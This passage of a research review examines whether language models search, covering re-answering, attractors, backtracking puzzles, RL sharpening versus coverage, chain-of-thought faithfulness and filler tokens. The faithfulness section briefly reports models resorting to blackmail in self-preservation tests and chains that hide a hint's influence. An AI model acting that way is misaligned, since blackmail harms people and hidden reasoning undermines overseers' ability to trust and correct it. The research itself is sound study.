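| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.962 |

Re-answering gave more similar solutions for every model measured, and the pattern held with a second embedding model. In one series on an AIME problem, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions used almost the same wording, made the same false claim about how cubes are distributed, and gave the same wrong answer, 147 instead of 735.

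Such repetition can make a series of attempts much less likely to succeed than independent sampling, even if each new attempt is as good as an independent one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model solves a problem on 30% of independent attempts. Eight such attempts then include at least one success 94% of the time. If the model instead has only a 10% chance of making a fresh attempt in each round after the first, and otherwise repeats its previous answer, the chance of at least one success in eight rounds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.97⁷, or about 43%.

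Repeating an answer is sensible when it is probably right, and the prompt "Please re-answer" gives no sign that it was wrong. Gu and colleagues therefore also showed the model its errors on every test, including the hidden tests used for grading. With this feedback, re-answering caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. This suggests that the larger models could produce useful alternatives but often failed to recognise that they needed one. The outside tests supplied the evaluation part of search, as we define it.

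Weaker feedback did not always lead a model to try a new program. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fifth, seventh and eighth solutions contained the same program, although the software kept reporting that it failed the same test.

Gu and colleagues also looked for signs of copying inside Qwen3-14B. Transformers use attention heads to fetch information from earlier text. Some of these, called induction heads, find an earlier passage like the current one and fetch what followed it. While the model wrote a new solution, these heads attended to the matching parts of its earlier solutions, whether those were right or wrong. This fits the copying explanation, but attention patterns alone cannot show that the heads caused the repetition.

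### Restoring exploration

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* describes this problem as getting stuck in an attractor, a set of similar answers that a method rarely leaves once it reaches it. Across 27 combinations of model, benchmark and method of revising answers, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within four rounds.

Getting stuck does no harm if the attractor contains the right answer. To estimate how often it did harm, the researchers compared pairs of runs by the same model on the same question. In 15.4% of the pairs where both runs ended in attractors, one attractor contained only wrong answers and the other included a right one. At least half that share of the attractors, 7.7%, were therefore wrong on questions where the model could do better. The true share may be higher, since this method misses questions on which both runs got stuck on wrong answers.

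The remedy was to switch at random between three models, one strong and two weaker. A model with different tendencies may move beyond a set of answers that another model would keep returning to. Switching reduced the share of runs that got stuck within four rounds by an average of 21.2 percentage points, compared with using only the strong model, gpt-oss-120b.

Switching between models also raised coverage by 3.3 points over parallel sampling. The parallel attempts came from the same mixture of models, so the variety of models cannot explain this gain, and later attempts must have benefited from what earlier ones contained. But part of this search ran outside any model, because a program decided which model would write the next answer.

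Mixed runs explored more, but they also abandoned correct answers more often, and simple mixtures were less accurate than the strong model alone. A schedule that gradually shifted the work to the strong model raised final accuracy by 2.2 points on olympiad mathematics and 2.3 points on a set of games. The researchers did not test frontier models, so we don't know whether the strongest current models get stuck as often.

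### Models that search by construction

With large models, we have to infer whether a chain of reasoning contains search. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by training small models to search on two puzzles, CountDown and Sudoku. In CountDown, the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. For example, given 96, 11, 78 and 22, the player can reach 16 with (96 − 78) − (22 ÷ 11).

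For each type of puzzle, they trained one model on the written record of a depth-first search, including its dead ends. In the example above, the search subtracts 78 from 96 to get 18, then tries 22 − 11 = 11. Subtracting 11 from 18 gives 7 and adding them gives 29. Neither is the target, so the search returns to an earlier point and tries other combinations. They trained a second model only on the correct solutions, without the dead ends. The CountDown models had 17 million parameters and the Sudoku models had 38 million.

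At test time, the searching model wrote one chain of up to 4,096 tokens. The solutions-only model produced many short attempts, and Qin and colleagues measured its coverage, which is reasonable for puzzles that are easy to check. They matched the two methods by arithmetic operations rather than tokens, because each token in a long chain takes more computation to produce. The solutions-only model did better on CountDown at every budget, but the searching model did better on Sudoku.

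How longer reasoning compares with parallel sampling depends on how good the search is and on how well short attempts do without it. The searching models searched in both games, so a model can lose to parallel sampling and still be searching. The size of a model's advantage over parallel sampling also doesn't measure how much it searches.

On CountDown, the searching model had learned an inefficient procedure. The search program that produced its training records had solved only 57% of the puzzles, and the model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the program. Increasing the model from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not help. The solutions-only model could learn better first guesses, and ten attempts were enough for most of the puzzles it could solve.

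Puzzle depth also mattered. A CountDown solution takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku grid has about 60 empty cells. When Qin and colleagues made CountDown deeper by joining two puzzles, the advantage of parallel sampling shrank or reversed. When they made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells, the advantage of the 38-million-parameter searching model shrank, though results for a smaller model were less clear. These results agree with the graph experiments of Mirtaheri and colleagues, where short attempts became useless as the graphs grew deeper.

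Another variant makes written chains harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues removed one intermediate step from the search records, so a new model had to work out that step without writing it. With the largest budget, this model solved 124 of 200 CountDown puzzles, while the original searching model, which wrote down more of its search, solved 102.

### Systematic and wandering exploration

A more direct way to find out whether a model searches is to read its reasoning and check which options it tries. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) did this in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, using a strict standard for good exploration. They describe a problem as a set of states, with rules for moving between them, a starting state and one or more goals. A dead end is a state that is not a goal and leads to no new states.

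They call an exploration systematic if every move follows the rules (validity), it reaches at least one goal (effectiveness), and every state it visits helps either to reach a goal or to rule out a dead end (necessity). They used eight tasks with known procedures, including listing permutations and finding the shortest set of edits between two words, and required the models to write their steps in a fixed format that a program could check. They observed eight kinds of failure.

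| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leaving the problem's boundaries | Using the same number twice when the rules forbid it |
| Omitting part of the procedure | Listing only some of the possible permutations |
| Backtracking incorrectly | Returning to the wrong decision point |
| Revisiting a state | Trying the same failed sum again |
| Looping without end | Alternating between two failed attempts |
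| Using an outdated state | Regrouping a point that already belongs to another group |
| Executing a step wrongly | Making an error in a long division |
| Drawing an unfaithful conclusion | Listing only a few of the attempts actually made |

Two cases come from the 24 Game, in which players make 24 from four given numbers. For 12, 13, 2 and 8, one solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 repeatedly, between other attempts, before giving a correct expression. QwQ-32B, an open-weights reasoning model from Alibaba, repeated one loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

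Lu and colleagues also explain why poor exploration can go unnoticed on easy problems. Suppose a solver explores a tree in which every junction has two branches. Let *q* be the chance that it does not miss the branch it needs at a junction, *d* the depth of the tree, and *m* the number of places where a solution lies. Their formula for the chance of finding at least one solution is

$$1-\left(1-q^{\,d-1}\right)^m.$$

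With *q* = 0.95 and a single solution, success falls from 81% at depth 5 to 38% at depth 20 and 8% at depth 50. With ten solutions, it is almost 100% at depth 5 and 99% at depth 20, then falls to 57% at depth 50 and 6% at depth 100. A benchmark of ten-solution problems that stopped at depth 20 would therefore make this careless solver look nearly perfect. The formula simplifies by treating the solutions as independent, although one missed branch can hide several at once.

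Lu and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way by asking six of them to list every distinct permutation of a set of items. As the number of permutations grew, the share listed eventually fell for all six, including OpenAI's o3, and it fell sooner for smaller models.

The models may have been searching despite these failures. A solver that tries a sum, sees that it gives 19 and tries another is searching, even if it later tries the first sum again. The standard also counts an exploration as systematic only if it finds a solution, so a solver could rule out every option it had time to examine and still fail. The chains in the 24 Game are better evidence for written search than a rise in accuracy would be, because they contain alternatives, a test of each one and a decision to move on.

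### How much weighing of alternatives real chains contain

Reasoning models often appear to reconsider an answer without changing it. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight models wrote after their first candidate answer. Most of the later reflection confirmed that answer, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. The text after the first candidate therefore added little to accuracy, although a model could already have compared several approaches before writing that candidate.

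Newer models may need less written exploration. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) find in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that traces from GPT-6 Astra branch far less than those from other frontier models at a similar depth, and omit many routine steps. Fewer written branches could mean that a model compares options in its activations, or that it has learned to recognise a good approach immediately. The number of branches doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

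A result in *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) has the same ambiguity. An outside program tried random sequences of reasoning moves and, for every model and task, found some chains that were both shorter and more accurate than the model's usual ones. These better chains were rare. Larger models had less room for improvement, which the paper attributes to "stronger intrinsic planning capabilities". But a larger model could also produce better chains from the start because it had learned better habits from solved examples, which in Millidge's terms would be amortised rather than direct optimization.

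*ARBOR* (2026) also points out that the usual automated counts of exploration, such as how often a model changes approach or repeats itself, don't record how one step depends on another. A passage that looks redundant may still matter. *ARBOR* cites work by Zhen and colleagues in which removing apparently redundant text from before the answer reduced accuracy.

### Removing failed alternatives from a chain

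If a model uses the alternatives it writes out, changing them should change what it does next. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) tested this on reasoning chains that had led to wrong answers in competition mathematics, 80 from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified branches that the models had tried and abandoned. The researchers cut each chain just after such a branch and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place.

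| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting a failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that abandoned attempts still influence a model's reasoning after it backtracks. In an ideal search, knowing that an option has failed would help the solver or at least do no harm.

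However, testing only chains that had ended in failure probably exaggerates the effect. A failed chain restarted early still has many chances to go right, while one restarted later keeps more of whatever caused the failure. Deleting a branch moves the restart earlier, so some improvement is likely even if abandoned branches have no special influence. A fairer test would also delete failed branches from successful chains, where those branches may have ruled out tempting mistakes.

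The summaries provide a partial check, because they remove most of a failed attempt's text but keep the information that it failed. In three of the four rows, a summary gave most of the benefit of deletion, so the full text apparently did more harm than the information that the attempt had failed. In the fourth row, for gpt-oss-120b's first failed branch, a summary helped very little.

Smaller edits usually have less effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tested several ways of removing or altering single reasoning steps, and in the great majority of cases none meaningfully affected whether the chain was sufficient. An edit may have no effect because the model never used the step, because another step contains the same information, or because the model writes the missing step again.

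In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address the last possibility by generating many continuations from the same point. They count the attempts needed before a sentence's content stays out of the chain, then measure how much the final output changes. Researchers could test for search in the same way, by removing an alternative until the model stops bringing it back, or by changing the written result of testing it, and then checking whether the model's choice changes.

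### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Feng and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect chains on the same questions. They generated 16 chains per question from ten models, using 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. For most models, shorter chains and chains with less review of earlier steps were more often correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where more review went with higher accuracy.

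The share of steps in abandoned branches was the best predictor of whether a chain was correct. For all ten models, chains with a smaller share were more often correct. When Feng and colleagues picked the attempt with the smallest share from 64 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, accuracy was roughly 5% to 13% higher than with a random pick.

This seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Welleck's finding that accuracy rises with length, but their prompts set the length, while in the experiment by Feng and colleagues the models decided when to stop. A model that immediately finds a good approach finishes quickly and is usually right, while one that begins badly may write a lot and still fail. Long chains can therefore be less accurate than short ones even if stopping every chain early would lower accuracy.

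Forcing a model to continue can also do real harm. Feng and colleagues cite several studies in which repeatedly adding "Wait" to a chain first raised accuracy and then lowered it. A simple model shows how this can happen. Let *A* be the accuracy before a round of review, *u* the chance that the review corrects a wrong answer, and *v* the chance that it spoils a correct one. Accuracy then changes by

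$$(1-A)u-Av,$$

which is positive only if *A* is below *u*/(*u* + *v*). Suppose a review corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of correct ones. A model with 50% accuracy gains 2.5 percentage points from one round, while a model with 80% accuracy loses 2 points. With enough rounds, both approach 67%. Reviewing can therefore help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones, even though the model reviews in exactly the same way.

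A decline in accuracy is consistent with search, because a search that scores its options badly can replace a good answer with a worse one. Best-of-n can do the same when a reward model gives some wrong answers very high scores. But a search that reliably identifies correct answers and keeps them would never lose one it had found, so a decline rules out that kind of search.

### Whether the written reasoning reports the computation

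All this evidence from chains depends on how faithful they are, meaning how well the text reflects what produced the answer. Feng and colleagues state that their analysis assumes faithful chains, and most attempts to find search by reading chains need the same assumption.

Macar and colleagues studied problems that came with hints and found cases where a hint changed the model's answer although the chain of thought never mentioned it. The hint influenced the reasoning slightly at many points, and the effect remained even when they removed the hint partway through. A reader of such a chain would see what looked like ordinary reasoning, with no sign of the hint's influence.

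Text can also suggest a reason that had little effect. In tests where models sometimes resorted to blackmail, Macar and colleagues found that removing the content of sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on what the models did. Similarly, a chain of thought could look like a search because it lists three approaches and rejects two, even though the model would have used the third anyway.

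*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on tasks that need as many steps in sequence as possible, any accuracy beyond what a model could reach without reasoning must come from the content of its chain of thought. But that content can matter without accurately describing how the model reaches its answer, and many ordinary questions don't need so many steps.

An unfaithful chain of thought can make a model seem to search more than it does, but a chain can also leave out search that happened, as it did with the CountDown model trained on shortened records.

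## Whether training moves the selection step into the model

A reasoning model can answer with a single chain, but its training used repeated sampling. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts each training problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. A single chain may do well afterwards because selection during training has already made most of the bad approaches unlikely. It may also do well because the model has learned to try approaches and reject bad ones itself, which *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes as a prevailing hypothesis.

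### How the training works

In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the model writes a group of attempts at one problem, often 8 or 16. A verifier, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average *μ* and divides by the group's standard deviation *σ*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive *A* more likely and attempts with a negative *A* less likely. The updated model then writes new attempts, and the process repeats.

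If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores +3.87 and the others −0.26. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, this happens in about 98% of groups. The score applies to the whole attempt, so two correct attempts in the same group score the same even if one went straight to the answer and the other tried three approaches first.

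Training can raise accuracy without adding any new solutions. Suppose it makes every correct attempt *w* times as likely relative to every wrong one. A success rate of *p* then becomes

$$p' = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

With *w* = 20, the success rate rises from 5% to 51%, although the model could already write every one of its correct chains. Researchers call this sharpening.

The model may memorise answers that passed on the training problems, but training helps on new problems only if the model learns something more general, such as which methods tend to work, what format the grader requires, or a habit of checking its results.

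### Comparing the trained model with many base-model samples

If training only sharpens the base model, the base model should solve the same problems as the trained model given enough attempts. Researchers compare the trained model's single-attempt accuracy with the base model's coverage at large *k*. They also compare the two models' coverage to see whether the trained model solves anything new.

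*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were more accurate on single attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problems, one 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

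In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell as training continued. On separate test problems of the same kind, all six training algorithms tested left the model's single-attempt accuracy more than 40 points below the base model's coverage at 256 attempts. Training therefore captured only part of the gain that sampling with a perfect verifier could deliver.

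To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning chains for the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain for 24 of them. They also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. Per token, these solutions were about as probable as the base model's own more typical ones.

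This evidence is weaker than it sounds, even apart from the small sample, because a chain can look ordinary token by token and still almost never appear. Small differences per token multiply, so if every token in a 1,000-token chain becomes 1% less likely, the whole chain becomes about 23,000 times less likely.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing the most likely next token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. They then drew 64 random attempts at each problem from the base model, and it solved all 29 at least once. It was right on 23.5% of single attempts and solved 91% of the problems within 16 attempts. The result shows sharpening on problems that were already fairly easy for the base model, but gives little evidence about hard ones.

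Some of the gain from training may come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. In a short training run with another small model, Du and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when the grader required a particular answer format, but much less when it ignored the format. A further 2,000 training steps improved the reasoning, raising accuracy without the format requirement from 30.0% to 40.8%.

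*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models, which could already reason at length. When the token limit was tight, most of the change in accuracy came from whether a model finished its answer. When models had enough tokens to finish, the trained models gained mainly by being right more often on problems that their starting models could also solve. Yang counted a problem as new if the starting model had finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. After subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved, new problems added at most 2.1 points on any test set. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that apparently only a trained model could solve, and only 3.5% held up under further sampling or a reading of the solutions.

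### How training can lose solutions

Training can raise average accuracy while lowering coverage. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts. Its coverage at 256 attempts is 99.4%. If training raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero, average single-attempt accuracy rises from 2% to 45%, but coverage drops to 50%.

Training is especially likely to make correct solutions to hard problems less likely. Yue and colleagues drew eight attempts per problem during training. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, so training rarely reinforces the correct solution. Meanwhile, updates from other problems may reduce the model's chance of producing it.

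In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) traced part of the loss to points where a model must choose between approaches without knowing which will work. They trained small models to find a path through a graph, using only examples of successful paths. When the examples ran from the start to the target, the first step was a choice between branches that looked equally good. Single-attempt accuracy improved steadily during training, while coverage at large *k* rose and then fell. By the end, the models were highly confident in their choice whether it was right or wrong. Coverage stayed almost perfect when the examples ran backwards from the target, because the models then had no choice to make.

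These models learned by imitating solutions, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause of such losses, although the researchers saw the same pattern when they tried reinforcement learning. Forcing more variety in the first tokens of each answer during sampling recovered some of the lost coverage without retraining, so the model could still produce some solutions that had become unlikely.

### Problems the base model never solved

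Other experiments found much larger gains on problems where the base model almost always failed. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted a puzzle game called Manufactoria, in which the player builds a machine that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions in that language. In one family of puzzles, the machine must accept any tape that contains a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after training.

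Rewarding only complete solutions did not work, because every attempt failed and scored zero. So Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, before switching to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then accuracy rose suddenly to almost 100%. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit did not help, and the model never solved one.

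The base model had no successes in 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. The model went from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding, and calling that change sharpening would stretch the word.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". Because they controlled everything the model had learned, they could check every step. They then rewarded it for reducing long strings to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On the two hardest sets of problems, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After the reward training, the model could succeed within 16. It had learned to combine rules in ways its original training data never showed, such as turning "bae"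 into "a" in one step.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a full-sized language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. On four sets of 40 problems each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while its starting version rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. Every success used at least one combined step. On 7 of 9 circuits, the model also correctly used a combined step that training had neither demonstrated nor required.

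However, the problems in both experiments were hard because the ordinary one-rule-at-a-time solution did not fit within the token limit. The experiments show that training created new, shorter procedures, but the base model might have solved some of the problems with a higher limit.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Zhang, Neubig and Yue first trained a small model on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, only single-attempt accuracy improved. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised coverage at 128 attempts by up to 42 points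 on longer problems.

Coverage therefore grew when the first stage of training had left room for improvement and the new problems were difficult but not impossible for the model. Standard mathematics benchmarks often fail the first condition, because models have already trained on a lot of similar material. The model also needed some basic experience with a new kind of story. It could transfer its skills when such stories made up 1% of its original training data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

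Model size may also matter. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems from six fields. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter base model overtook its trained version at 64 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the 32-billion-parameter base model did not catch up with its trained version within the range they tested. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, both trained models solved problems that their base models did not. Cheng and colleagues also found that making sampling more random raised the trained models' coverage at large *k*, so where two curves cross depends partly on the sampling settings.

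The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on when it begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying it directly to partly trained models raised both single-attempt accuracy and coverage at 32 attempts, while applying it after the models had been trained on worked solutions raised only single-attempt accuracy. But 32 attempts may be too few to settle the matter, since in some of Yue and colleagues' comparisons the base model overtook the reinforcement-trained one only after hundreds of attempts.

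### Why coverage cannot show whether training taught search

Suppose a base model picks one approach to each problem at random and succeeds 20% of the time. With eight independent attempts, its coverage is 83%. One trained version learns to recognise which approach suits each problem and succeeds on 83% of single attempts. A second still picks approaches at random, but it tries up to eight within one chain, checks each, and stops when one works, so it also succeeds 83% of the time. Comparing either trained model with the base model gives the same result, although only the second has moved the sampling loop into its own reasoning.

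Sharpening can make a model search more often. Suppose the base model explores several approaches in 10% of its chains and succeeds in 40% of those, while its other chains succeed 5% of the time. If training left only the correct attempts, the share of chains that explore would rise from 10% to 47%, even though the base model could already write all of them. Yue and colleagues found that their base model's correct solutions to the hardest AIME problems tended to be long and reflective. Saying that the base model could already solve a problem may therefore mean that it could already search but rarely did so.

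A model can also solve entirely new problems without searching, so solving them doesn't show that it searches. For example, a model that has learned to build a machine that detects one colour pattern may be able to use the same recipe for any other pattern. The combined steps that Abdulsalam and colleagues found are a clearer example, because they replace several steps of work with one learned shortcut. In Millidge's terms, this is amortised optimization. The longer word problems of Zhang and colleagues require more arithmetic, but they don't necessarily require the model to consider alternatives.

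| | The model has not learned to search | The model has learned to search |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage does not grow** | It chooses a good approach immediately | It tries several known approaches within one chain |
| **Coverage grows** | It learns a new recipe or shortcut | It learns to back out of dead ends on problems too deep to solve by luck |

### Evidence that could tell them apart

A better test would use problems where nothing shows in advance which choice is right. One example is a set of new mazes with ten junctions, each with two passages that look the same until the wrong one comes to a dead end. The model sees each part of the maze only when it gets there. A base model that guesses at each junction and never turns back has a 1 in 1,024 chance of solving a maze, so its coverage after 1,024 attempts is 63%. If its trained version solves nearly every new maze in one run, it must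 have learned to turn back and try another passage, because the right route is different each time and a learned preference for certain routes wouldn't help. By the usual comparison, this would count as sharpening, since the base model already solved most of the mazes.

The model cannot see the whole maze. If it did, it could work backwards from the exit, as in the reversed examples of Nguyen and colleagues, and avoid the choices altogether.

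Reinforcement learning can teach this kind of behaviour, at least in simple settings. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that, in a model of path-finding, reinforcement learning teaches efficient backtracking, while imitating the shortest paths can leave a model with a search that takes exponentially long. The proof is consistent with the results of Mirtaheri and colleagues, whose small graph models began to backtrack after training on their own successes.

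*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies how models learn to switch actions after their own failures. In its artificial world, whether they learn this depends on how many groups of attempts are likely to include one that switches and succeeds. If one attempt in 10,000 does so, for example, 10,000 groups of 16 attempts should include about 16 such groups. Successes on different tasks all strengthen the same general habit, so a behaviour that is very rare on any one problem can still become common. Sampling the base model can therefore help predict whether training will teach it to switch, but it cannot confirm that training did.

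On ordinary problems, researchers would have to compare what the models write. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) reports that final-answer rewards often push models to try out branches and correct themselves. But in a small training run by Yang, the model used words such as "wait" and "actually" half as often after training, with no change in accuracy on problems that it finished both before and after. So training does not always increase visible exploration, and some of what looks like exploration may just be hesitation.

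Yang also looked for the steps that made trained models succeed where their starting models usually failed. In a random sample of problems, an AI reader identified 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in the starting models' attempts. In 17 cases, the starting model took the step even in wrong attempts but did not follow it through. The trained model may have become better at carrying out the step, or better at recognising that it was worth pursuing. Only the second would be an improvement in selection, and searching for missing steps cannot distinguish the two. Researchers would also need to look for new decisions, such as dropping an approach after a failed check, and confirm that the check made the difference by editing the chain of reasoning.

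The most informative cases would be problems that the base model never solves, even with many attempts and tokens. If the trained model solves them by trying alternatives that the base model never tries, and its choices depend on their results, training has probably taught it to search in a new way.

Training might also improve the model's ability to judge its own work. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, inserted mistakes into solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the hidden activations of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. Over 13 stages of training, the model's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its coverage at 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but the classifiers did not improve measurably. The model apparently did not get better at representing mistakes, although it may have made more use of what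 it already represented. The accuracy gain was also small, so the experiment does not rule out that a larger gain would come with better representations of mistakes.

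## Computation that never appears in the text

A model that must answer immediately cannot search in writing, so it has to do any reasoning in its hidden activations. Researchers can measure this hidden computation by forbidding written reasoning and recording what the model still gets right. They can also vary how much processing the network can do before it answers, which helps show what kind of computation it is doing.

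### Choosing from a list without writing

In a small 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had to pick the best item from a short list. Each item was a row of digits plus a position in that row, and its value was the digit at that position. The third digit of 3-2-1 is 1, the first digit of 2-1-3 is 2, and the second digit of 2-3-1 is 3, so the last item is the best. This is about the simplest search possible, since the options are given and the model only has to evaluate them and choose.

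In one version the models could reason in writing. In another they read the instructions, then the list, and replied with a single letter. With this order, a network can compute each item's value at the tokens where the item appears and compare the values at the end. In the hardest version the list came before the instructions, so the models had only a few tokens left in which to compute and compare the values, using what they had stored about the items.

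Both models did much better when they wrote out their work. Without writing, GPT-4-turbo had some success when the instructions came first, but GPT-3.5-turbo had none. Neither model could do the task from memory, but this failure is weak evidence about search because the models also struggled to find a single item's value when the instructions came last.

The transformer's structure also gives a reason to expect this order of difficulty. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in the text, so one learned procedure can evaluate ten items if they are at ten positions. The network would need ten copies of that procedure in its weights to evaluate all ten in parallel at a single position. A longer text can therefore help a model compare options even if the extra words mean nothing.

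### Meaningless text can raise accuracy

Researchers test for computation that never appears in the text by placing filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites early experiments in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it.

Later models do benefit from filler. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems and made them reply with only a number. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, solved 45% of the problems when it answered at once and 51% when it first read the numbers from 1 to 300. Showing it the problem five times or adding 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text also raised the score to 51%. The same model solved 90.6% with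 up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, a much larger gain than filler gave.

Greenblatt also tested generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each. The table shows accuracy without written reasoning.

| Model | No filler | Counting to 100 | Problem shown ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
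| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |

The small changes for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B could be chance, but the large drop for Gemini 3 Pro could not, so a change in accuracy does not necessarily mean a change in the amount of computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found a similar effect in a version of Qwen3-235B. On a multiplication task where the model scored about 90%, filler made of animal, fruit or colour names cut its accuracy to almost zero, while Fibonacci numbers raised it by 1.5%. Some filler apparently changes how the model interprets the task. Every kind of filler helped on a counting task, and none helped on an arithmetic task.

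Greenblatt's results are consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic. Filler also helped on word problems where the arithmetic is the easy part for people, but arithmetic may still have limited the model's performance.

To put the gains on a common scale, Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each competition problem would take a good high-school contestant. With the problem shown five times, the model solved about half of those rated at three to four minutes. For models able to use the repeats, repetition increased the length of the problems they could solve by a factor of about 1.3. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from 43 benchmarks and 14 models, that the length of tasks models can solve without written reasoning, measured by how long the tasks take humans, doubles about every 373 days. If the two scales are comparable, repeating the problem is equivalent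 to about five months of progress.

However, the time a person takes to solve a problem measures how hard it is for people. A person might need three minutes for a long sum that involves no choices, or for a puzzle where most of the time goes on false starts. A model might solve either by recognising a familiar type of problem. So the trend shows that models do more and more without writing out steps, but it doesn't show that they consider more alternatives.

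### Filler makes the computation wider, not deeper

Adding 300 dots to the input of a 60-layer model gives it 300 more positions at which to compute, but the computation at each position still passes through only 60 layers. When the model writes a reasoning token, that token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, where later steps can build on it. A dot can't carry a result, even if the model writes it, because it is the same whatever the network has just computed.

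Pfau and colleagues point out that a forward pass with filler dots is still a TC0 computation, which has fixed depth, as long as the number of dots grows no faster than a power of the input size. So if the standard conjectures are right, adding dots within that limit will not let a transformer track five shuffled cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps.

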